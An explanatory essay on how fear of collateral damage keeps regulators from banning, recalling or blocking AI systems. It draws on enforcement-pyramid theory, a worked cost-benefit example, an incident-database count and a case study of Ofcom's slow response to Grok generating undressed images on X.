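# When fear of disruptive side effects stops regulators from using AI enforcement powers

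## The powers to stop an AI system and what using them can break

Governments can sometimes stop an AI system outright. Depending on the country and the product, an authority may ban the system, block it, recall it, suspend the licence of the firm that runs it or order the firm to delete it. Using these powers can hurt people who did nothing wrong. American law on medical devices, which covers AI software that reads scans as well as ventilators and pacemakers, takes this danger into account. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm, it must order the maker to stop distributing it, and after offering a hearing it may order a recall. But under section 360h of the U.S. Code, *Notification and other remedies*, the recall cannot include devices in a hospital if removing them would endanger patients more than leaving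 them in use.

Using an enforcement power can cause collateral damage, meaning harm to people other than the offender. Patients may lose a device they depend on, for example, and customers, workers and unrelated businesses can suffer too. A regulator that expects such damage may delay using a drastic power, soften it or not use it at all. Regulators leave powers unused for many other reasons, so it takes some care to show that fear of collateral damage was the cause in a particular case.

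### The main powers

In the United States, most of the drastic powers that apply to AI come from older fields of law such as product safety, road traffic, consumer protection and trade. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) traced many of them in *The Law of Stop*, along with the newer powers that the European Union and several Asian countries have written specifically for AI. The main powers are listed below.

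| Power | Who holds it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking or suspending a service | Chinese regulators, for generative AI services; in Britain, a court | The whole service, for everyone in the country |
| Recalling a product | The FDA for medical devices; the US road-safety regulator for vehicles; in the EU, national authorities for high-risk AI systems and the European Commission for general-purpose AI models | Sale of the product, and sometimes use of copies already in service |
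| Suspending a licence | The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), for driverless cars | The firm's licensed activity in the state |
| Ordering a model deleted | The US Federal Trade Commission, by its own order or through a court | The model, along with other models and algorithms that the firm derived from the same unlawful data |
| Export control | The US Commerce Department | Access by foreigners, or by everyone if the firm cannot tell its users apart |
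| Shutting down computing facilities | No public authority, under any AI instrument in force that Perez examined | Everything that runs on the machines |

A power's name is a poor guide to how much disruption it causes. When the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the fix was a software update, and every car stayed on the road. An export control can affect many more people than its wording covers. In June 2026, one led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users because it could not sort them by nationality.

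A regulator can also use only part of a power. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that earlier corrective steps had not fixed the fault. Rides on city streets continued, and Waymo voluntarily took its cars off freeways in other states, according to *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* (Dnistran). The freeway ban is an intermediate measure between a warning and a full stop. Under the DMV's 2026 rules, a company whose cars enter a closed emergency zone may similarly face "permit restrictions or suspension", according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,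 Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Scholars of regulation use the term "enforcement pyramid" for a full range of such steps, from persuasion at the wide base to the harshest sanction at the narrow top.

Laws written for AI contain few of these steps and few drastic powers. Perez reviewed forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and AI companies' safety frameworks. Only seven contain a binding stopping requirement: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Some of these are narrow. California's act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within ninety-six hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for all other customers. Only three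 of the instruments provide a way to halt a system in operation, and the EU's act leaves the halt to private parties. A business using a high-risk system must suspend its use when it sees a serious risk, and the system must have a stop button, which the person overseeing it may press but a public authority may not.

Perez's count leaves out vehicle codes and other laws governing activities that existed before AI was used in them. For example, California's power over driverless cars is not among the seven.

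### Where collateral damage comes from

The simplest source of disruption is the number of people who use one service. Waymo has said it provides more than 1 million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, CBS News reported. If the DMV had fully suspended the company's permits over a fault the department had found on freeways, all those passengers would have needed another way to travel.

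People may not know that they depend on a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task and on which other firms build products. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that every system built on a model inherits its capabilities, and that no single application reveals them all. This shared dependence also makes it harder for a regulator to withdraw the model, because an order prompted by one dangerous use also disables any translation tool or accounting program that runs on it. An emergency order gives customers no time to switch, whereas companies plan for the disruption when they retire a model voluntarily. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models already in use, OpenAI gives customers advance notice and a transition period, and Amazon's hosting service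 helps them migrate.

Unrelated customers may also share the physical machine an AI system runs on. Perez identifies six places at which someone could halt an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself through other software. They are the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers and the electricity supply. Different firms usually control the program's server and the model's servers. Cutting the power to a shared machine would disrupt the other customers and might corrupt logs that investigators need. It might not even end the activity, because the agent's program can restart elsewhere and any orders it has already sent remain in effect.

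Hosting companies do have finer controls. *Beyond Training* describes a range that runs from slowing a customer's access, to suspending that customer, to retiring one version of a model and, in catastrophic conditions, to closing the platform. It reports that four vendors offer part of this range. But none of the AI instruments in force that Perez surveyed is directed at hosting companies, so for now a regulator would have to rely on the host's cooperation or a more general power.

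How much harm any of this does depends on whether users have an alternative. Under the FDA's regulation on device recalls, in a copy hosted by LegalFix, the exception for hospitals does not apply if the hospital can immediately replace the device with an equivalent one. Two hospitals with the same faulty machine could therefore be treated differently if only one has a replacement available. Users of AI may well have no substitute. Perez reviewed American continuity rules for health care, banking and the power grid, and found none that requires an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI.

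The device statute is also unusual in requiring the regulator to compare the two risks. Perez found that two of the American proposals for an AI shutdown power would have someone weigh the disruption a shutdown could cause, and neither has become law.

### Other reasons for not acting

A harmful system may keep running even when regulators aren't worried about side effects, because the facts may not meet the legal threshold for stopping it. Korean agencies can demand an emergency shutdown only to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Under China's 2023 rules, regulators can suspend a generative AI service when the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. An agency that doesn't act because such conditions aren't met is obeying the law, whether or not it also fears side effects.

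Weak evidence also makes regulators hold back. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout of 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A district court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the spill itself must have caused some of the damage. A regulator that tried to stop all of a company's AI products on evidence about one of them would risk the same objection. Evidence about AI is also harder to get. Perez observes that the businesses that use a model cannot inspect it and that regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate one, so both rely on the developer's account.

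Some authorities could not act even if they wanted to. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, counting the EU as one, and found only 22 percent of the provisions in binding law. Almost every body that these governments had set up to evaluate models lacked any power to act on its findings. From the outside, such a body looks the same as a regulator that is afraid to act. An authority may also have the legal power but lack the technical means, if nobody has built a way to halt the system in time.

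Political and trade pressure is harder to separate from concern about side effects, because officials who yield to pressure have good reason to cite the public's convenience instead. Schwab and colleagues discuss the views of Anton Leicht, who criticizes attempts to govern leading developers from abroad. He considers European enforcement against those companies politically fragile and thinks international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats AI development as a strategic interest. If Leicht is right, a European regulator might leave a model on the market because it fears the American government's reaction, while giving little thought to the model's users.

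Finally, the regulator may have concluded, correctly, that stopping the system would do more harm than good, in which case restraint is not a failure. An FDA official who leaves a flawed device in a hospital that has no replacement is doing what Congress intended. This differs from mere fear of disruption because somebody has compared the harms, and an agency that has done so can usually produce the comparison. But even if the regulator chose correctly among the powers it had, the public can be badly served when a narrower power would have ended the danger with little harm, and the fault then lies with whoever designed the powers.

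Fear of side effects is therefore a good explanation only when the authority had a usable power and enough evidence to meet the threshold, no outside pressure accounts for the delay, and the authority held back because of what using the power would do to others. Statements from the time that give this reason are the best evidence. The explanation is also stronger if the authority moved quickly once someone offered it a milder option.

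### How often AI systems go unstopped

Perez's count of how often harmful AI systems are stopped is the broadest so far. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code 1,400 incidents under fixed definitions, and resolved their disagreements by preset rules and personal review. Removing cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80 percent. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 voluntarily, agencies and governments ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. Infrastructure providers or automatic mechanisms inside the system made the rest.

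For each incident without a stop, the models also classified whether one had been feasible. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but something it required did not exist. Perez classed the missing requirement as legal authority in 506 of these cases and as technology in 126. Legal authority was what was missing in 92 percent of the cases involving economic harm but only 20 percent of those involving physical harm, where usually nobody had built the means to intervene.

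The database holds only reported incidents, and a system that someone quietly switched off in time is unlikely to appear in it. Many incidents were also over before anyone could react. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016, for example, counts as "no stop" because a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not qualify. The 80 percent therefore does not measure how often regulators failed. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80 percent of cases but on feasibility in only 60 percent. When Perez rechecked 24 cases chosen for their difficulty, on which the models had agreed, 5 needed correction.

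The split between law and technology is even less reliable. A rule in Perez's instructions classified deepfakes and similar material spread through platforms as a legal gap, and both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. A reader who doubts that platforms can reliably screen such material might count those 249 cases as technical, which would lower the legal share from 80 percent to about 41 percent. Perez tested a smaller change, affecting 78 cases, that lowered the share to 68 percent.

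On either reading, roughly two-thirds of the unstopped incidents lacked a power or a tool, so regulators' fear of using a power cannot explain them. A stop was available in the other 340, but that count is high. The models often disagreed about whether a stop had been available or merely possible, and where no other rule applied, Perez counted the disputed cases as available. The 340 also include cases in which a company could have switched off its own product and chose not to, which has nothing to do with enforcement. Perez did not code anyone's motives. Fear of disruption may explain some of the 340, and it may also have kept legislatures from creating some of the missing powers, but only the record of a particular decision can show that.

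## Why a threat that costs too much to carry out may not deter

Fear of side effects can weaken a drastic power long before a regulator has to decide whether to use it. Companies can see who a ban would hurt just as clearly as the regulator can. If they conclude that the regulator would never accept the damage, they have little reason to fear the ban.

A simple comparison captures the reasoning. Let H be the harm to the public that a measure would prevent, D the value of deterring other violations later, and C the cost of the measure to the public, including collateral damage. A regulator that weighs these correctly acts when

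H + D > C

A company that knows C is the larger side expects the regulator to hold back, so it discounts the threat. The formula leaves out the company's own loss, which determines how much the company fears a measure, while C determines whether the regulator will use it. A ban on a popular service tends to make both the company's loss and C large.

### A worked example

Suppose, for simplicity, that D is zero and the regulator detects every violation. A company can earn 10 by breaking a rule, which would harm the public by 40. The regulator's only power is a ban, which would end that harm but cause the public 100 in new harm because so many people rely on the service. A ban would leave the public 60 worse off than tolerating the violation, so the regulator does nothing. The company foresees this and breaks the rule. Making the ban harsher on the company would not deter it, because it does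 not expect to be banned.

Suppose the regulator now has an intermediate measure, such as an order to switch off one feature. Under this partial restriction, the public loses 15 but avoids 30 of the harm, and the company loses 20. The public gains 15 on balance, so the company should expect the regulator to impose the restriction if it breaks the rule. Breaking the rule would then gain the company 10 and lose it 20, so it does better to obey. If it obeys, the regulator doesn't need to impose the restriction, and the public avoids the loss of 15.

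The company might still break the rule and then defy the restriction. Suppose that when the regulator imposed the restriction, it announced that a ban would follow after a notice period, and many users have since moved to other services. The ban would now cause only 30 in harm to the public, while defiance brings back the full harm of 40. The ban is now worth using, so a company that would lose more from a ban than from the restriction has good reason to comply.

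| Measure | Harm prevented | Cost to the public | Net gain to the public | Does the regulator use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | 40 | 100 | −60 | No |
| Partial restriction | 30 | 15 | +15 | Yes |
| Ban after a notice period | 40 | 30 | +10 | Yes, if the company defies the restriction |

The regulator can credibly threaten a ban only as a response to defiance. If the company obeys the restriction but keeps causing the remaining 10 of harm, a ban that causes 30 of disruption is still not worthwhile. The notice period also makes the ban less disruptive only if users have a substitute to switch to. If they have none, the ban still causes close to 100 of disruption when the period ends. In that case the company can safely defy the restriction, and the intermediate measure loses much of its force.

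An intermediate measure can be too mild to deter. If it costs the company only 5, the company still makes a profit of 5 from the violation. Imperfect detection also weakens deterrence, so even the restriction that costs 20 deters only if the company thinks the regulator will catch it more than half the time.

A regulator can also escalate too slowly. Suppose the violation lasts a year and does its harm evenly, while most of the cost of each measure comes from the initial shock to users. After six months, only half the harm, or 20, is left to prevent. The restriction would stop three-quarters of that, or 15, which only equals its cost. The ban, even at a cost of 30, stopped being worthwhile after the third month. A regulator that spends half a year on warning letters has lost its reason to do anything stronger, and a company that understands this will answer the letters slowly. If the violation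 would go on indefinitely without a ban, a late ban may still be worthwhile, but the company keeps what it earned in the meantime.

The example assumes that the company knows what the regulator will do. In reality, the company has to guess at C, and public anger or a new minister might push the regulator into a ban that does more harm than good. If a ban would cost the company 200, even a 5 percent chance of one is an expected loss of 10, enough to cancel the profit from the violation. A cautious company might therefore obey even if it mostly disbelieves the threat, though the threat deters less the surer the company is that the regulator won't carry it out.

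### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the classic account of this problem. It describes agencies whose only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that an agency can do it only for the most extraordinary offences, and its implied demand to "cooperate or else" has little credibility. A very stringent law can thus produce very little regulation. The book compares such an agency to a country that has nuclear weapons but no conventional forces. It finds the same problem in criminal justice, where juries that think death too harsh a sentence for rape will not convict rapists, and many police officers will decline to arrest drunk drivers who face mandatory imprisonment.

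In these examples, people hold back mainly because the punishment is out of proportion to the offence, which is a separate concern from collateral damage. If the station had committed a worse offence, closing it would be fairer, but its viewers would lose just as much. Either concern gives a company reason to doubt that the regulator will carry out its threat. Ayres and Braithwaite expected firms to take little notice of a maximum penalty that an agency lacks the political capacity to deliver.

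They proposed adding the missing punishments. They imagined five offences of rising seriousness and a law with only two punishments, suited to the third and fourth. Both punishments are too severe for the two lesser offences and too lenient for the gravest one, so the agency needs at least three more. In their example, the enforcement pyramid rises from persuasion through a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution and a temporary shutdown or licence suspension to permanent licence revocation. The size of each layer shows how much of the agency's work happens at that level.

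An agency moves up and down the pyramid by tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory that the political scientist John Scholz introduced to the study of regulation. The agency cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it, and cooperates again once it complies. The agency tries persuasion first because it is cheap and because punishment insults managers who already want to obey the law. Ayres and Braithwaite thought such managers were common, partly because of fieldwork in nursing homes. The agency escalates against firms that exploit its patience. When every breach leads to a negotiation, a firm gains by stalling, since delay postpones the expense of complying and may win concessions. Penalties and inspections that increase as the firm resists can cancel that gain.

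Ayres and Braithwaite kept the drastic power at the top because they believed it makes persuasion work at the bottom. In their example, a taxpayer named Smith thinks of cheating, then of trouble with the tax office, and then of himself as an honest man. He never calculates his chances of getting away with it. When an auditor later treats an innocent mistake as fraud, Smith forgets about honesty and fights. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore argued that the best power is "threatening but never threatened", and they called an agency that speaks softly while holding such a power a "benign big gun".

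Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that the more severe an agency's ultimate sanction, the more of its work it can do by persuasion, but their evidence was thin. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies had found a cluster with enormous powers that they never or hardly ever used. The central bank could take over other banks, for example, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the study could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. These agencies also hardly ever prosecuted anyone, so they were not working their way up an enforcement pyramid. One of them, the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, could revoke licences, a sanction of the kind Ayres and Braithwaite considered too drastic to be credible on its own. Persuasion may have worked because broadcasters feared even a small chance of losing their licences,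 or the tribunal may have relied on it because it was weak. In 1987 its own chairman called it "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in its legislation.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, includes a practical test of this idea in its toolkit for assessing enforcement and inspections. The test is whether the available sanctions are "light" enough for inspectors to use when needed and "strong" enough to outweigh the profits of a violation. In the worked example, the immediate ban is not light enough, the penalty of 5 is not strong enough, and the partial restriction meets both conditions. The OECD warns that where only very severe sanctions exist, such as closing an establishment, agencies in most jurisdictions will very rarely use them because of the economic and social consequences and the likely political backlash. It recommends a range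 of milder responses, including warnings, published inspection results and fines, with return visits to check that they have worked. Assessors apply the test by reading laws and guidance, so it does not cover whether inspectors actually move from milder to harsher sanctions, which is the focus of much of the criticism of the pyramid.

### Objections to climbing step by step

In Ayres and Braithwaite's basic model, the regulator's next step depends on whether the firm cooperates. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, argued that it also depends on much else. They drew on fifty interviews with staff of Britain's environment department about seven areas of enforcement, from fishing to pesticides. An agency may keep to the mildest measures because it lacks money, legal tools or political support, or because it fears how business will react. Evidence requirements may also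 hold it back. In some fisheries cases, inspectors needed evidence that would probably stand up in court even to send a written warning.

Baldwin and Black also found many areas where several authorities shared the work. For instance, the department, local councils and the police all dealt with illegal waste dumping. Firms may then not know whose demands matter, and a threat from one authority loses force if another seems relaxed. AI companies could easily face the same confusion, since several US agencies each hold a different drastic power over AI.

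These limits make it harder for a regulator to escalate through a pyramid of sanctions, but a regulator that has only a ban is no better off, because an agency short of money, evidence and allies will find a ban harder to impose than a fine. Baldwin and Black themselves noted that some sanctions, such as revoking a major utility's licence, can be so severe that even threats to use them are not credible. Their criticism is better read as a warning to legislatures that intermediate measures need staff and political backing as well as legal authority. Braithwaite has since proposed that states too weak to escalate against powerful corporations enlist other organisations to help apply pressure.

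Some firms hardly respond to regulators at all. Competition or industry culture may influence them far more, so the early steps waste time with them. Baldwin and Black saw a case for finding out why firms break a rule and starting with tougher measures for those unlikely to listen. Braithwaite had already conceded part of this. In a later version of the theory, the regulator still negotiates first, but then uses deterrence against calculating firms and takes the licence away from incompetent or irrational ones.

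Baldwin and Black also reported the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that escalation can be unfair, because a firm that causes widespread harm but cooperates can receive a light penalty while a minor offender who resists is punished severely. Guidelines that tie each enforcement step to the seriousness of the offence would reduce this problem but make escalation slower and more bureaucratic.

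Even regulators who believe in the pyramid have had trouble using it. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) reports that gradual escalation "has proved challenging in many respects". It attributes part of the pyramid's popularity to the support it gives inspectors who want professional autonomy, so the number of agencies that have adopted it is weak evidence that it works. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and van Wijk, 2009) found that inspectors used different styles in comparable cases and faced obstacles to using the style that best suited a case. Firms also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended. That might make a threat more believable, but it undermines the persuasion that is supposed to come first.

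*Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), the broadest review of the evidence, found mixed results. It identified 24 examples that researchers had observed directly, most involving tit-for-tat enforcement. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in 8 and worse in 6. In the other 10, the outcome depended heavily on how regulators applied it and how firms experienced it. The successes include higher tax revenue in Florida, but half of the favourable findings included no figures. Studies cited in the review also suggest that the approach works better when firms know the regulator will carry out its threats, and that a reputation for softness undermines compliance across an industry.

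The review compares the whole approach with conventional command-and-control regulation or with leaving matters to the market. It does not isolate the effect of a legislature adding intermediate measures to an existing drastic power. The history of nursing home and bank regulation is more informative on that question.

In *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, Gezelius (2019) hypothesized that escalation works best when regulated people support the law's content and accept the legislator's authority. If so, a company that considers a foreign government's AI rules illegitimate might treat each escalation as a provocation, and the regulator would have to rely on the company's fear of the harshest sanction.

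### When to start at the top

*Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017) describes two situations in which gradual escalation is inappropriate. In the first, there is a serious risk of imminent harm that is catastrophic or irreversible. In the second, the regulator and the firm have no continuing relationship, so the regulator may get only one chance to influence the firm's behaviour.

The formula gives the same answer for grave harm. If the violation in the worked example threatened the public with a loss of 400 instead of 40, an immediate ban costing 100 would be well worth it, and the company would have good reason to believe the threat. The decision is harder when the harm is grave but uncertain. A one-in-ten chance of losing 400 is an expected loss of 40, so the ban again looks too expensive. The regulator could investigate further, but the disaster might happen in the meantime.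 An interim measure, a temporary order made before an investigation has finished, is useful here because a short stop usually costs less than a permanent one and the regulator can reverse it.

A regulator may also start with tough enforcement to show that it is serious. *Responsive regulation in practice* describes local officials in China's Jiangsu province who enforced a new energy-efficiency rule coercively at first and relaxed once they knew which firms were willing to comply. Where the rule of law is weak, the review adds, firms may take a friendly start as a sign that they can manipulate the regulator. But returning to persuasion can be difficult, as Baldwin and Black pointed out, because punishment damages the relationship on which persuasion depends. A ban is also harder to undo than strict inspections, because lifting it does not bring back customers who have left.

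A shutdown power can support milder steps, even in an industry capable of catastrophe. After the near-meltdown of an American nuclear plant, the industry set up its own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Some plants ignored its advice, peer pressure and increasingly threatening letters. After five years, the institute turned to the government regulator, which had the power to close a plant. Gunningham and Sinclair credit the scheme's success to this "gorilla in the closet". Five years would have been far too long if one of those plants had been in immediate danger.

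Gunningham and Sinclair also noted that some sets of sanctions include mild and severe penalties but nothing in between, and suggested that governments could fill the gap through private bodies. AI hosting companies are an obvious candidate because they can already slow or suspend a customer's access. According to *Beyond Training*, Google's hosting service has consent-and-revocation procedures for designated models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable. A regulator that could call on such procedures would have an option short of a ban.

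### Other ways to make a backstop believable

Adding intermediate measures is one way to make companies believe that a regulator will use its backstop, the power it holds in reserve for when every milder step has failed. Another is to take away the regulator's choice about whether to use it. Ayres and Braithwaite compared mandatory punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it, which shows the enemy that the army cannot retreat. American banking law has a provision of this kind, called prompt corrective action, which specifies what the federal deposit insurer should do when a bank's capital reaches particular levels. Baldwin and Black mentioned it as an obstacle to responsive enforcement because it limits the agency's discretion. But that limit also makes the threat more convincing to a bank that is unsure whether the agency will act.

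Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposed similar triggers for the AI systems that leading developers use internally. A system that scored as more dangerous or less robust would automatically face stronger safeguards, such as isolation from networks, restrictions on the tools it can use, slower deployment and independent audits. The controls could also tighten at once if a system crossed a pre-declared threshold in a test for dangerous capabilities. Mehta would calculate part of the score by multiplying a system's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. Reach is the share of users and other systems it could affect. It also determines much of the collateral damage from switching a system off, so the systems with the highest scores may be the most disruptive to stop.

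Mehta's triggers mostly tighten safeguards rather than shut systems down, so an automatic response would cause fairly little disruption. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot. Neither of the two US government bodies Mehta suggested as coordinators has a mandate to require AI incident reports or to enforce the scheme.

An automatic ban would be riskier because a company could set it off by breaking the rule by mistake, which would leave the public 60 worse off in the worked example. Legislators might suspend the ban at the last moment to prevent that harm, and a company that expected them to would discount the ban just as it discounted the regulator's threat.

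A government can instead prepare for the drastic step so that it does less damage. Large banks draw up resolution plans, or "living wills", that set out how the authorities could wind them down without wrecking the financial system. Mehta proposes an equivalent tier of stricter requirements for AI developers whose failure would have wide effects, along with response plans agreed before any emergency. For an AI service, preparation might mean a tested substitute and a way for customers to take their data with them. In the worked example, preparation would have to cut the ban's damage from 100 to below 40 before the ban became worth using.

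The offender can bear part of the expense of enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite described how the US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded firms such as the broker E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on wrongdoing inside the firms. Firms cooperate to avoid something worse, so the agency can tell an offender that punishing it will be cheap "because you are going to help us hurt you".

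Companies benefit if enforcement against them would be very disruptive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether the frontier AI industry is too big to fail. It would be if it posed a risk of catastrophe large enough to trigger an emergency government response, and seemed so important to the economy or national security that the government would be willing, or forced, to prop it up. Such a government would also find it hard to threaten a leading company with closure. Each hospital or ministry that comes to depend on a model makes a ban more disruptive, so a company can weaken the threat by growing. Regulators can therefore demand preparation for that disruption more easily before customers become dependent.

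A regulator can also build a reputation for carrying out its threats despite the harm this does. D, set at zero so far, is the later harm that banning one company would prevent by deterring others. If D is 70, H and D together come to 110, and a ban that does 100 of harm becomes worthwhile even though it does more harm than good in this case. Such deterrence could be valuable. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on experience with American price controls in the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms will obey any rule and 5 percent will try to evade it. The remaining 75 percent will probably comply, but only if the threat to the 5 percent is credible.

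Ayres and Braithwaite thought that one famous case might be enough, if the agency acted when it had political support and had given the company ample warning. They advised against vindictive punishment, which would make the agency look unjust and provoke resistance. Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, later qualified the claim that a tough sanction at the top pushes enforcement down towards persuasion, arguing that violence at the top can be counterproductive. A nonviolent sanction such as a ban on an AI service could also backfire, because users who suddenly lose the service may well turn against the regulator instead of the company.

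Some agencies have tried to gain the reputation without carrying out a severe threat. British water-pollution inspectors, whose cases led to derisory fines, talked up the humiliation of a court appearance instead. A bluff like this works until a determined company goes to court, and an agency that loses the first time it uses a drastic power may be worse off than if it had never tried. D also depends on how many other companies could be deterred. Only a handful of firms develop the most advanced AI models, though each would closely watch what happened to a rival. A regulator answerable to the users of the banned service may also find it hard to justify harming them to deter other companies.

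## Britain, Grok and the power to block X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could give its chatbot, Grok, a photograph of a real person and get back an image of that person undressed. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and Musk also controls X. Some of the victims were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

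Sharing such images was already a crime in Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 allows a court to have a website blocked, and ministers talked openly of using that power. But Ofcom, the regulator for broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, has not sought a block. By early December 2026 it had not even provisionally found that X broke the law.

### From complaint to investigation

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). X answered on time, and by then it had limited the image tool to paying subscribers. The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, called that restriction an insult. In *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (DSIT, 2026), she reminded xAI that the law includes a power to block services, promised Ofcom "full support" if it used that power, and said she expected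 an update "in days not weeks".

Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images before changing its service, tried to keep them from British users, removed them quickly and kept children away from pornography. The same day, Kendall said that the investigation "must not take months and months" (*Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). Two days later, a speaker in the House of Lords asked whether Ofcom would seek orders making payment companies and advertisers withdraw from X if the company kept refusing to comply, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026).

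X gave way that night, saying it would stop Grok from editing images of people in revealing clothes and would block users from generating similar images of real people in countries where this is illegal, according to AJ Bell's *UK welcomes new Grok restrictions after outcry over deepfakes*. Ofcom called this "a welcome development" and carried on with its investigation. Prime Minister Keir Starmer also welcomed the change, according to V2 Radio's *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026).

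X made these changes nine days after Ofcom first contacted it and two days after the investigation began, so the threat of a block may have helped. But X was also under other pressure. Kendall had announced that creating or requesting such images would become a criminal offence, and the affair had become what Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* calls a global scandal. The timing alone doesn't show which of these mattered most to X.

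The investigation is still open, but Ofcom narrowed it on 14 October, according to the latest update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that, under specific conditions, accounts that had not passed an age check could see pornography that X had put behind an age gate. The fault was not directly connected to the Grok reports, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without finding whether X had breached them, to concentrate on X's duties concerning illegal content. It said it aimed to publish another update later in the year. Also on 14 October, Ofcom warned X that it still had concerns about illegal hate and terrorist material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

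The age-gate episode is an example of persuasion at the base of the enforcement pyramid. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X was among the "good early examples" of companies changing their behaviour (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). The weakness of persuasion is that a company can wait until the regulator complains and pay nothing for the harm done before then. X could still be fined for its handling of illegal images, but other companies have so far seen it pay no penalty over Grok.

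### How business disruption measures work

To block a website, Ofcom must ask a court to order other companies to cut off access to it. British law calls these orders business disruption measures. They are more severe than the ordinary penalties, which Ofcom can impose without a court once it has completed an investigation. It must first gather evidence, issue a provisional notice and consider the company's reply. It can then order the company to take specific steps, fine it up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, or do both.

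| Measure | Who has to act | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, or order to take specific steps | The provider of the service | A breach, established by a full investigation |
| Service restriction order | Payment companies, advertising networks, search engines | A continuing breach, and an order proportionate to the risk of harm |
| Access restriction order | Internet providers, app stores | As above, and a service restriction order has failed, or would probably fail, to prevent significant harm |
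| Interim version of either order | The same outside companies | A likely breach, harm too serious to wait, and prima facie grounds for the full order |

Under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a court can make a service restriction order only if the provider has broken an enforceable requirement and is still breaking it. One of four conditions must also be met: the provider has ignored steps that Ofcom ordered, it has failed to pay a fine, it would probably ignore an order if Ofcom made one, or the risk of harm justifies going to court at once. The last condition allows Ofcom to apply for an order before finishing an investigation, but Ofcom must still satisfy the court that the breach is continuing.

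The court must then consider the rights of the provider, the companies that would have to carry out the order, and the service's British users. Collateral damage is therefore part of the legal test, much as it is in the American rule on recalling medical devices.

Under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a court can order a full block only if cutting off money and advertising has failed to prevent significant harm, or is unlikely to prevent it. The block must also avoid affecting people's access to other internet services as far as possible. Either kind of order can apply to part of a service, so in theory a court could act against Grok's image tool and leave the rest of X running. But web traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider can usually tell which site a customer is visiting but not what the customer does there. It would probably have to block all of X or none of it.

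The requirement of a continuing breach became a serious obstacle once X had changed the tool. Ofcom could no longer rely only on what Grok was producing and would have had to show that X was still breaching some duty. That may have been possible, because restricting a feature does not make up for never having properly assessed its risks. But a court would have found it harder to call a block proportionate once the most visible harm had stopped, or at least fallen.

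Interim orders are for urgent cases, and their conditions look easier to meet. Under section 145 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must show that the provider is "likely" to be failing and that the potential harm is too serious to wait for proof. The court must also see prima facie grounds for thinking that a full order would succeed. Section 147 sets similar conditions for an interim block and also requires that a lesser order would not be enough.

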